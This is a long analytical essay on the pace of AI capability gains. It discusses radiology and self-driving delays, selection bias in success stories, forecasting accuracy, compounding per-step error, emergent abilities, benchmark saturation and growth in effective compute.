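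Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that they also had 44% less reading to do. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often ones the screening missed, were 12% less common with AI, but a difference that size could easily be chance.

A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial didn't test whether the AI would have done as well alone. Testing this one way of using one program took nearly five years. Recruitment began in April 2021, the researchers then had to wait two years to see which women developed cancer between screenings, and the full results came out in January 2026. Over roughly the same period, language models went from failing most of the MATH problems to proving open theorems.

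### Housework

In 2010 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, had a robot fold 50 towels it had never seen before. It succeeded every time, but took about 25 minutes per towel. Robots were not doing the laundry within a few years, though a reasonable person might have guessed they would be, since this one was already accurate and only its speed was poor.

In 2026, most household robots are still floor cleaners. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, and planned to have its staff steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't yet learned. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites an optimistic Wall Street analyst who thinks a general-purpose humanoid for household chores is about a decade away, because both the hardware and the AI models need to improve. Even the slow-progress scenario in LEAP,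 a regular survey of experts and forecasters, had such robots arriving sooner than he expects, so people who follow the subject closely seem to disagree by years.

### Why these tasks took so long

In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software's label for her switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Almost no trips include a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, so a car can drive well on average for a long time without anyone learning how it handles one. Rare cancers and odd household objects pose the same problem.

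Go has rare positions too, but AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of practice games without hurting anybody. A car can't practice this way on real roads, because its mistakes could injure pedestrians. Developers get around this with simulators, in which Waymo has driven billions of miles, but a simulator is only a good test of the situations its makers recorded or thought to include.

Proving that a system is safe is slow as well, for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose a fatal crash happens with probability $p$ on each mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

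$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

A clean record is convincing only if a car no safer than average would have had less than a 5% chance of achieving it by luck. This requires $e^{-pn} < 0.05$, so $n$ has to be at least about $3/p$. Americans have roughly 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles. If each death is treated as a separate crash, a car would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death just to show that it is no worse than an average driver.

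Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with a slightly lower death rate and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12 and a half years. Waymo reached 270 million miles only in 2026. The evidence on injuries became convincing much sooner because injuries are far more common than deaths.

People also need these systems to be reliable in a way that most AI benchmarks don't measure. A coding model that fails half the time can still be very useful, because a programmer can run tests and throw away the bad attempts. But nobody wants a robot that breaks one plate in fifty, and the more steps a chore has, the more likely the robot is to break something.

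Some of the delay had nothing to do with ability. Driverless taxis need permits and insurance, and hospitals have to decide who is responsible when a program misses a tumour. A radiologist also does much more than look at images. AI can therefore surpass people at the central skill of a job years before it takes over the job, so a list of "slow" cases based on replacement will make AI look slower than one based on skill.

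### What a list of successes can show

Suppose someone tells you about 12 tasks on which AI went from barely competent to superhuman within five years. It is tempting to conclude that this usually happens. But the same 12 tasks could come from very different worlds, as these invented counts show:

| Invented counts | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which AI became barely competent | 15 | 120 |
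| Superhuman within five years | 12 | 12 |
| Slow, stalled or still in progress | 3 | 108 |
| Share that were fast | 80% | 10% |

If the 12 tasks were a random sample, they would be overwhelming evidence for World A. The chance that all 12 are fast is about 7% if each has an 80% chance of being fast, and one in a trillion if each has a 10% chance. But if the person only ever mentions fast cases, you would hear 12 fast cases in either world, and you would learn only that at least 12 exist.

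Counting the other 108 tasks in World B brings the estimate down to 10%, but that is a bit too low. Suppose AI became barely competent at 40 of those 108 tasks less than five years ago, and at all 12 fast ones earlier than that. We don't know yet whether those 40 will be fast. Leaving them out gives 12 fast cases in 80, or 15%. If all 40 turned out to be fast, the figure would be 52 in 120, or 43%. Someone counting in 2015 might have classed Go as stalled, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

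In practice people do mention slow cases, only less often. If $s$ is the chance that a fast case gets into the discussion and $f$ is the chance for a slow one, then

$$\text{odds you hear} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{s}{f}.$$

Suppose four out of five examples you hear are fast, and people are five times as likely to mention a fast case as a slow one. Dividing the 4 to 1 odds you hear by five gives true odds of 0.8 to 1, or a 44% chance that a given task is fast. That chance is still substantial, so the correction weakens the argument from past successes but doesn't show that the next task will be slow.

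Sceptics' choice of examples is biased too. They often cite self-driving and radiology because the predictions about them were so bold and public. AI Forecast Ledger sets out to log the most prominent predictions about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 had come true. Because these predictions were chosen for their prominence, the result doesn't show that 80% of forecasts about AI are too bold.

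Actual cases are also hard to count because there is no agreed way to decide what counts as one task. Mathematics could be one fast case, or dozens if we count fields such as number theory and geometry separately. Reading mammograms might be a fairly successful case within radiology, which is a slow one. We could get almost any percentage of fast cases by dividing tasks differently, so I'd put little weight on a precise base rate from either side.

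### Forecasts made in advance

Forecasts can avoid this bias because people write the questions before anyone knows the answers, which keeps slow cases in the sample along with fast ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions from a 2022 tournament with what happened. The 169 participants were either experts in the relevant fields or superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. By the time of the comparison, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

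Four of those were about how well AI would do on particular tests. Three were about language models' scores on the MATH problems, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What happened | Chance experts gave it | Chance superforecasters gave it |
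|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So their underestimates of AI didn't come from a general habit of expecting too little from technology.

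Four questions are not much evidence, and better language models raised the scores on all of them, so this may be closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Individual forecasters also did no better across all the questions than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

Later forecasts mostly erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions, including his own, with what had happened over the previous 18 months. In December 2024, the median guess among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted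 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

Forecasters who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI, a research group, helped to analyse a survey of 421 people, half of whom thought that machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median predictions for the end of 2025:

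| Question | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The mistaken forecasts for SWE-bench Verified are a small example of how this pattern can mislead. Some forecasters reasoned that scores on a test usually shoot up once they start climbing, so they predicted a score close to the maximum. Scores rose from 72% to 81%, which was less than they predicted.

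Leaders of AI companies also expected progress too soon, though not by much. Todd found that things they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger lists as a miss the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, but at Anthropic the share had passed 80% by May 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years, was too fast by a similar margin. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of its pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes about 16 to 18 months.

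A record of underestimates doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be too low, because forecasters learn. Todd says his predictions improved once he stopped expecting progress to fall back to its slower pre-2024 rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Naam, who doubts that self-improvement will run away, grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

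Writing questions in advance also leaves one kind of selection in place, because somebody has to choose the questions. Tests with automatic scoring make convenient questions, and they are also the kind of task AI has learned fastest. Surveys that asked about a wider range of tasks had more mixed results. Katja Grace surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, and AI went on to reach the language and programming milestones sooner than they expected and the robotics milestones later.

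## How scoring can make steady progress look sudden

Scores on AI tests often stay near zero for years and then climb most of the way to 100% in a year or two. The forecasters who guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified relied on this pattern. Sometimes the AI was improving steadily the whole time, but the scoring hid the early progress.

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, an AI gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is $p$ multiplied by itself $n$ times:

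$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 100-step task | Steps in a task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes but leaves the 100-step score near zero. A further rise to 99.9% takes the 100-step score from 0.6% to 90%. Someone who saw only the middle column would think AI couldn't do the task at all and then suddenly learned how.

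The last column comes from setting $p^n$ equal to one half and solving for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$ when $p$ is near 1. Since $1-p$ is the error rate, a model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that time horizons like METR's can therefore keep doubling even while each gain in per-step accuracy is smaller than the last.

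One test of this used a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words, each paired with a number, and must keep a running total of the numbers as the words come up one at a time. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. By the fifteenth step, though, fewer than half the runs were still free of errors, even for the best model, Qwen3-32B.

In another version, models received all the words at once and could reason before answering. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, the models' per-step accuracies would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%, respectively. A test would need thousands of one-step questions to tell the three models apart.

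### When mistakes can be fixed

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing can undo them. But programmers fix most of their mistakes when a test fails. Suppose an AI gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the chance of success on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Learning to repair errors this often helps the AI as much as making a tenth as many, and could by itself produce a jump in its score. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts, they found that newer models were much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it.

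Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, and the more they replaced, the worse the model did at step 100. Larger models were no more resistant. Models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Not all steps matter equally. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time) had much effect on success. That makes $n$ smaller than the length of the text suggests, but doesn't change the shape of the curve. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a large set of controlled trials in which the decline predicted by $p^n$ was the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length, and then their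 success rate dropped sharply.

It is harder to tell what happens on METR's more realistic tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. An AI with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. But Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve and found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate would imply, and more slowly still for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

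That conclusion may be premature, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing on half of all tasks, and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average success is 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks, well above the 25% that a constant 50% chance per hour would give. The AI is still just as likely to fail in the second hour of any given task as in the first, but nearly all of its two-hour successes are on the easy tasks.

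Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses repeated attempts to get around this problem. If the failure rate stays constant during each task, an AI should succeed on both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on a single attempt at a two-hour task. In METR's original data, the five frontier models succeeded on both attempts more often than this predicts, which is evidence against failure rates that fall during a task. But the result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and METR's later data are less clear. For now, $p^n$ is a reasonable first approximation, and nobody knows how far agents depart from it on long tasks.

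### The argument over "emergent abilities"

In 2022 many AI researchers thought that language models acquired some abilities suddenly as they grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' scores would not predict it. On a test of short sums such as three-digit addition, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did far better.

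Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether models understand a word in context, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, without the kind of redesign they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the jumps. If a test gives no credit for a partly correct answer, small improvements can accumulate without raising the score. On six of the tasks, small models assigned increasing probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But Wei and colleagues noted that some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which require only one answer, so improvements can't compound across steps.

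Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring might explain nearly all of the apparent jumps. A sum with a five-digit answer is a five-step task in the sense above. Raising a model's accuracy on each digit from 50% to 95% raises its accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 77%. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

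They also gave the models many more arithmetic problems. A model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions, which looks the same as having no ability. With enough questions, even the small models did better than chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring.

More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two kinds of scoring. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point only if the model's top choice was correct. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

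Multiple-choice scores can jump for a different reason. A model that gives the right option a 30% probability gets no credit if one wrong option has 31%, but full credit if the wrong options have 25%, 25% and 20%. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting how the model spreads its probability over the wrong answers, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

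Some tasks still show an abrupt start to improvement under finer-grained scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two sets of exam questions and a set of school maths problems, models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the researchers also tracked the probability that models assigned to the correct answer, and found the same threshold. Past the threshold, scores rose gradually rather than all at once.

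Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that luck, which neither side had considered, can also make steady progress look sudden. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes on addition. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers they started from. At many sizes, some models could add numbers longer than any in training and the rest couldn't, with a clear gap between the two groups even when error was measured on a continuous scale. The share of successful models rose smoothly with size. A laboratory that trains only one model of each size could see repeated failures and then a success, and may conclude that the ability needs a model of that size.

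Sudden changes also happen inside a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small language models through training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right next token stayed tiny and then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same time, parts of the model learned which earlier text to attend to. When the researchers transferred those attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy could do most of the task too. The jump is good evidence that the model itself changed suddenly, because a probability has no pass mark that could make steady progress look sudden.

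*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not others. The jumps that remain under a different score are mostly in small models or on narrow skills. A broad ability such as programming depends on many narrow skills, and if a model acquires them at different times, its average score will rise smoothly. Programming as a whole would improve suddenly only if the model acquired many of these skills at once, which would be an unusual coincidence, or if they all depended on one underlying skill.

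### Grokking

The most extreme delay between mastering practice problems and solving new ones is called grokking. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small network on half of all possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Within 1,000 training steps, it solved nearly all the problems it had practised. It could solve few of the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to solve nearly all of them.

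Anyone watching only the score on new problems would have seen little reason to keep training. The change was probably less sudden inside the network. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed the inner workings of a network trained on a similar problem and found that a general method had been forming gradually for some time before the score rose.

Grokking probably has little to do with the record of AI overtaking people. It happens when a network is trained repeatedly on a small set of examples, and Power and colleagues found that the delay was much shorter with larger sets. Language models are trained on most of their text about once, so researchers have had to redefine grokking to look for it there, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, did find delayed learning of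 this kind for five points of English grammar. But these delays occur within one model's training, whereas chess programs took decades to improve because people had to invent better ones and build faster computers.

### Tests written to be just out of reach

Researchers have little use for a test that current models already pass, so they usually write one that those models fail. TruthfulQA, for example, is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, chosen partly because GPT-3 got them wrong. GPT-3 therefore did badly on it at every size. The first score on a chart of such a test is always low, and it doesn't show how much AI had improved before the test existed.

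The score then rises quickly if the questions are of similar difficulty. On METR's curves, tasks that a model completes 50% of the time are four to six times as long as those it completes 80% of the time, and tasks it completes 20% of the time are four to six times longer still. For tasks of one fixed length, going from 20% success to 80% therefore requires the time horizon to grow 16- to 36-fold, which is four or five doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that takes about 14 to 19 months, with no change in the pace of progress.

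Tests also stop being useful at the top. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 tests of language models and called a test saturated when it could no longer reliably separate the best ones. They took the gap between the first and fifth best scores, $s_1 - s_5$, divided it by the amount of random error to expect in that gap, $\text{SE}$, and turned the result into an index between 0 and 1:

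$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}.$$

To estimate the random error, they treated a test with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so that a few very large tests wouldn't dominate the results. For example, if a test has 400 questions and the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%, the expected error is about 9 percentage points, $R$ is 0.22 and the index is 0.95, which is very high. If the fifth model had scored 80%, the index would be 0.29, which is low.

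By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests were saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. That included 43% of the tests less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old.

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of age was modest, and comparing age groups alone, it could have been chance. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean less random error. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference:

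- Keeping the questions secret didn't help, although only four of the tests did this.
- Tests that asked for written answers saturated about as often as multiple-choice tests.
- Questions written individually lasted no longer than questions generated from a template.
- Tests in several languages were less saturated, but they were also newer, which explains most of the difference.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on the $\sqrt{n}$ adjustment. If the 400-question test above counted as 400 questions, its index would fall from 0.95 to 0.38, and it would no longer be saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found that removing the adjustment moved 82% of the tests into a different one of their five categories, although it changed the ranking from most to least saturated only a little. A high index also doesn't mean that models have mastered a test. If five models all scored 30% on a test, the formula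 would count it as saturated, but Akhtar and colleagues would call it stagnated, since models may still have a lot of room to improve.

Nearly half of AI tests have become saturated, many of them within two years, so researchers have to keep replacing them. Each new test starts with low scores because its writers made it hard. A chart of AI test scores would therefore show one steep climb after another even if AI improved at a steady rate.

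### Whether the jump matters anyway

All-or-nothing scoring changes how far behind an AI seems before it overtakes people, but not when it overtakes them. If a person gets 99% of steps right, an AI passes that person at 99%, whether we count steps or whole tasks. The same is true of when it passes a beginner, so the time it takes to go from beginner to expert level doesn't change either. An AI that gets 95% of steps right looks weak but promising next to a person who gets 99%. If we count only whole 100-step tasks, the same AI completes 0.6% of them and the person completes 37%. The AI then looks hopeless, and people who judge it by that score will be surprised when it catches up.

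This no longer holds exactly if people recover from mistakes better than AI does. Hamilton's fits suggest that human success rates fall more slowly than AI's as tasks get longer. An AI could then be ahead of people on one-hour tasks but behind on two-day ones, and it would overtake them at a different date for each task length.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that an ability can improve smoothly under a finer score while appearing to jump under an all-or-nothing one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, raises the question of whether such an ability should still count as emergent. The jump is still real for someone who needs the finished task, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for them. For example, a payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't reach the right account, even if every other digit is correct.

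Suppose a research project has 1,000 steps at which an uncorrected mistake would ruin the result. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and the formula holds, the error rate falls tenfold in a year:

| | Accuracy per step | Mistakes per project | Chance of a flawless project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| After one year | 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| After two years | 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

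A researcher who checks every step sees the AI improve steadily, from ten mistakes per project to one, and then usually to none. A laboratory that wants to leave the AI unattended can't use it at first, because only one project in 23,000 would succeed, but a year later more than a third would. The starting accuracy is invented, and many mistakes in real research are recoverable, since a researcher can rerun an experiment that crashed. But a bug that silently corrupts the data can ruin months of work, and if a project contains enough risks like this, the switch from supervised to unattended work will be abrupt.

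However, anyone who tracked the mistakes per project could predict this switch. When a jump comes from compounding, people can predict it from the underlying smooth trend, as long as they measure the trend and it continues.

The same arithmetic explains some of the slow cases. A self-driving car can become ten times safer and still need a human driver. Steady progress can look like years of failure before the AI succeeds at the whole task, which then looks sudden. The length of this apparent failure depends on how reliable the AI has to be before people will let it work unsupervised.

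We know least about how AI performs at high levels of reliability. Ord compared two curves that fit METR's data about equally well. On one curve, the tasks that AI can finish 99% of the time are a twentieth as long as on the other. At the recent doubling rate, the curves differ by about 16 months on when AI could do a given task that reliably.

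## Growth in computing and algorithms against the width of the human range

Scoring affects how sudden AI's progress from beginner to top human level looks, but the time it takes depends on the skill gap between beginners and the best humans and on how fast AI improves. Chess ratings measure both. By AI Impacts' dates, programs took 49 years to gain the 2,051 points between a beginner's 800 and Garry Kasparov's 2851, or about 42 points a year. At ten times that rate, they would have taken about five years, and people would now cite chess as an example of sudden progress.

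Most tasks have no rating scale like this one, so researchers often measure the distance in effective compute instead. Suppose an AI that beats the best human takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that performs like a beginner. The human range is then four orders of magnitude wide, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. If $W$ is this width and $g$ is the number of orders of magnitude that developers add each year, the crossing time is

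$$T = \frac{W}{g}.$$

If the human range spans four orders of magnitude of effective compute, developers who add half an order of magnitude a year take eight years to cross it. Developers who add two a year take two years, even though the humans are no easier to beat.

The width $W$ depends on the AI method as well as on the range of human skill. If the best human is $R$ rating points above a beginner, and each tenfold increase in computing power adds $s$ points, then $W = R/s$. A better method can shorten the time AI takes to cross the human range by reaching the same strength with less computing power, which adds to $g$, or by gaining more points from each tenfold increase, which reduces $W$.

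### What computing power buys in board games

The clearest measurements of $s$ come from Hex, a two-player board game. Players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training and rated them by having them play each other.

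With very little training, the networks played at random, and slightly more training made no visible difference. Past a threshold, their ratings rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, until they played perfectly. A network with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two games in three. The rise was smooth, though Jones had wondered whether he would see sudden jumps, as if a network had grasped some key idea.

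The flat stretch at the start is one reason a field can fail for years and then improve quickly. The flat stretch also lasts longer for harder problems. Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven, so perfect play on a 9×9 board took about 2,400 times as much as on a 5×5 one.

Jones warns that Hex may be unusually simple, but *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports the same pattern for AlphaZero's method in Connect Four and Pentago, with ratings rising in proportion to the logarithm of computing power.

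Older chess programs gained much less. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, puts the gain at 30 to 60 points for each doubling of hardware, or about 100 to 200 for a tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 800 to 2851 takes 34 to 68 doublings. Since the crossing took 49 years, effective compute in chess must have doubled every 9 to 17 months. If hardware doubled every two years, it supplied about 25 of the doublings, and better programs and bigger machines supplied the rest.

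By spending more on chips, a developer can quickly get an increase in computing power that would otherwise take decades. Going from one chip to the 5,000 that generated AlphaZero's practice games adds 3.7 orders of magnitude, which at the Hex rate would be worth about 1,850 points, or 90% of the human range in chess. A single chip would take about 25 years to become 5,000 times faster at one doubling every two years. However, a developer can't keep doing this, because the next increase of the same size would take 25 million chips.

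### How fast developers are adding effective compute

Language models have no common rating like the one in chess, and individual tests become useless within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. The method uses models that took more than one test to work out which tests are harder, and can then compare models that never took the same test.

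They then separated the effect of computing power from the effect of better methods, using the equation

$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is the computing power used to train it, $k$ is how much capability rises with computing power, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. To find $k$, they compared larger and smaller models in the same family, which Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of

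$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

each year. This is the best available estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency, but it is very rough. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because $k$ is so uncertain. Two of the three model families gave estimates of four- and fivefold a year, while the third gave twentyfold.

Overall capability rose by 0.55 units a year. With the same $k$, that corresponds to a 26-fold yearly increase in effective compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. Dividing out the sixfold gain from methods leaves training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. That figure is calculated from the other two rather than from a direct count of chips, so it is just as uncertain as they are.

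GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above the original GPT-4, which is equivalent to about 500 times as much effective compute. Ho and colleagues also found that these scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well. By their formula, ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about four times as long.

By these figures, better methods account for a little over half of the progress. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses a higher share, perhaps 60% or 80%, with the rest coming from more training compute and more spending on data.

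At Anthropic, methods seem to matter even more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), includes the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that he attributes the growth in capability mainly to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, with fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations each.

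"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data.

Some of the biggest recent gains came with almost no change in pretraining loss. According to 凤凰网, GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index that combines many capability tests, while o1, which had reasoning training, scored 142.5. Epoch AI found that its version of this index rose by six points a year for models without such training, so the difference equals about two and a half years of progress at that rate. The best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

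A new method or a burst of spending can look like AI speeding up its own development. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic's speedup may have come from adopting large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, rather than from the AI research agents that many people credit.

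There is a similar argument about pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. This is plausible for OpenAI, but Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in 2026, so a backlog at one company can't be the full explanation.

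### Why progress often speeds up once something works

Other technologies have also improved fastest soon after they first worked. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a couple of tweets' worth of text and failed after three weeks. The first laser was too dim for its inventor to get a publishable photograph of its spot.

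Improvement then tends to be fast, and not just because the technology starts from a low level. The time it takes to double performance gets shorter:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest artificial light | Doubled about every 10 years, 1800 to 1945 | Doubled about every 6 months for over 15 years after the laser (1960) |
| Average speed across the Atlantic | Doubled in about 300 years under sail | Doubled in about 50 years with steam, then twice in under 40 years with aircraft |
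| Telecommunications (bandwidth times distance) | Doubled every 6 years | Doubled every 2 years after fibre optics |

With the laser, the brightest light became about a billion times as intense in 15 years. At the earlier rate, its intensity would have less than tripled.

Korzekwa suggests that inventors skip many easy improvements because they are trying to make an invention work at all. Once it works, they can make those improvements, and they learn more from each unit they build. Money probably also speeds up progress after the first success, though he doesn't discuss it. Few people will pay for 5,000 chips to run a method that has never worked, but a crude success makes it much easier to raise the money.

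$g$ tends to be highest in the years just after a method starts to work. If the first working version performs like a human beginner, AI will cross the human range during those years. Someone who estimated $g$ from earlier decades would expect a much slower crossing.

Computer chips are a counterexample, because their performance improved smoothly for decades even as engineers replaced the underlying technology several times. Chess programs also improved at a fairly steady rate over the long run.

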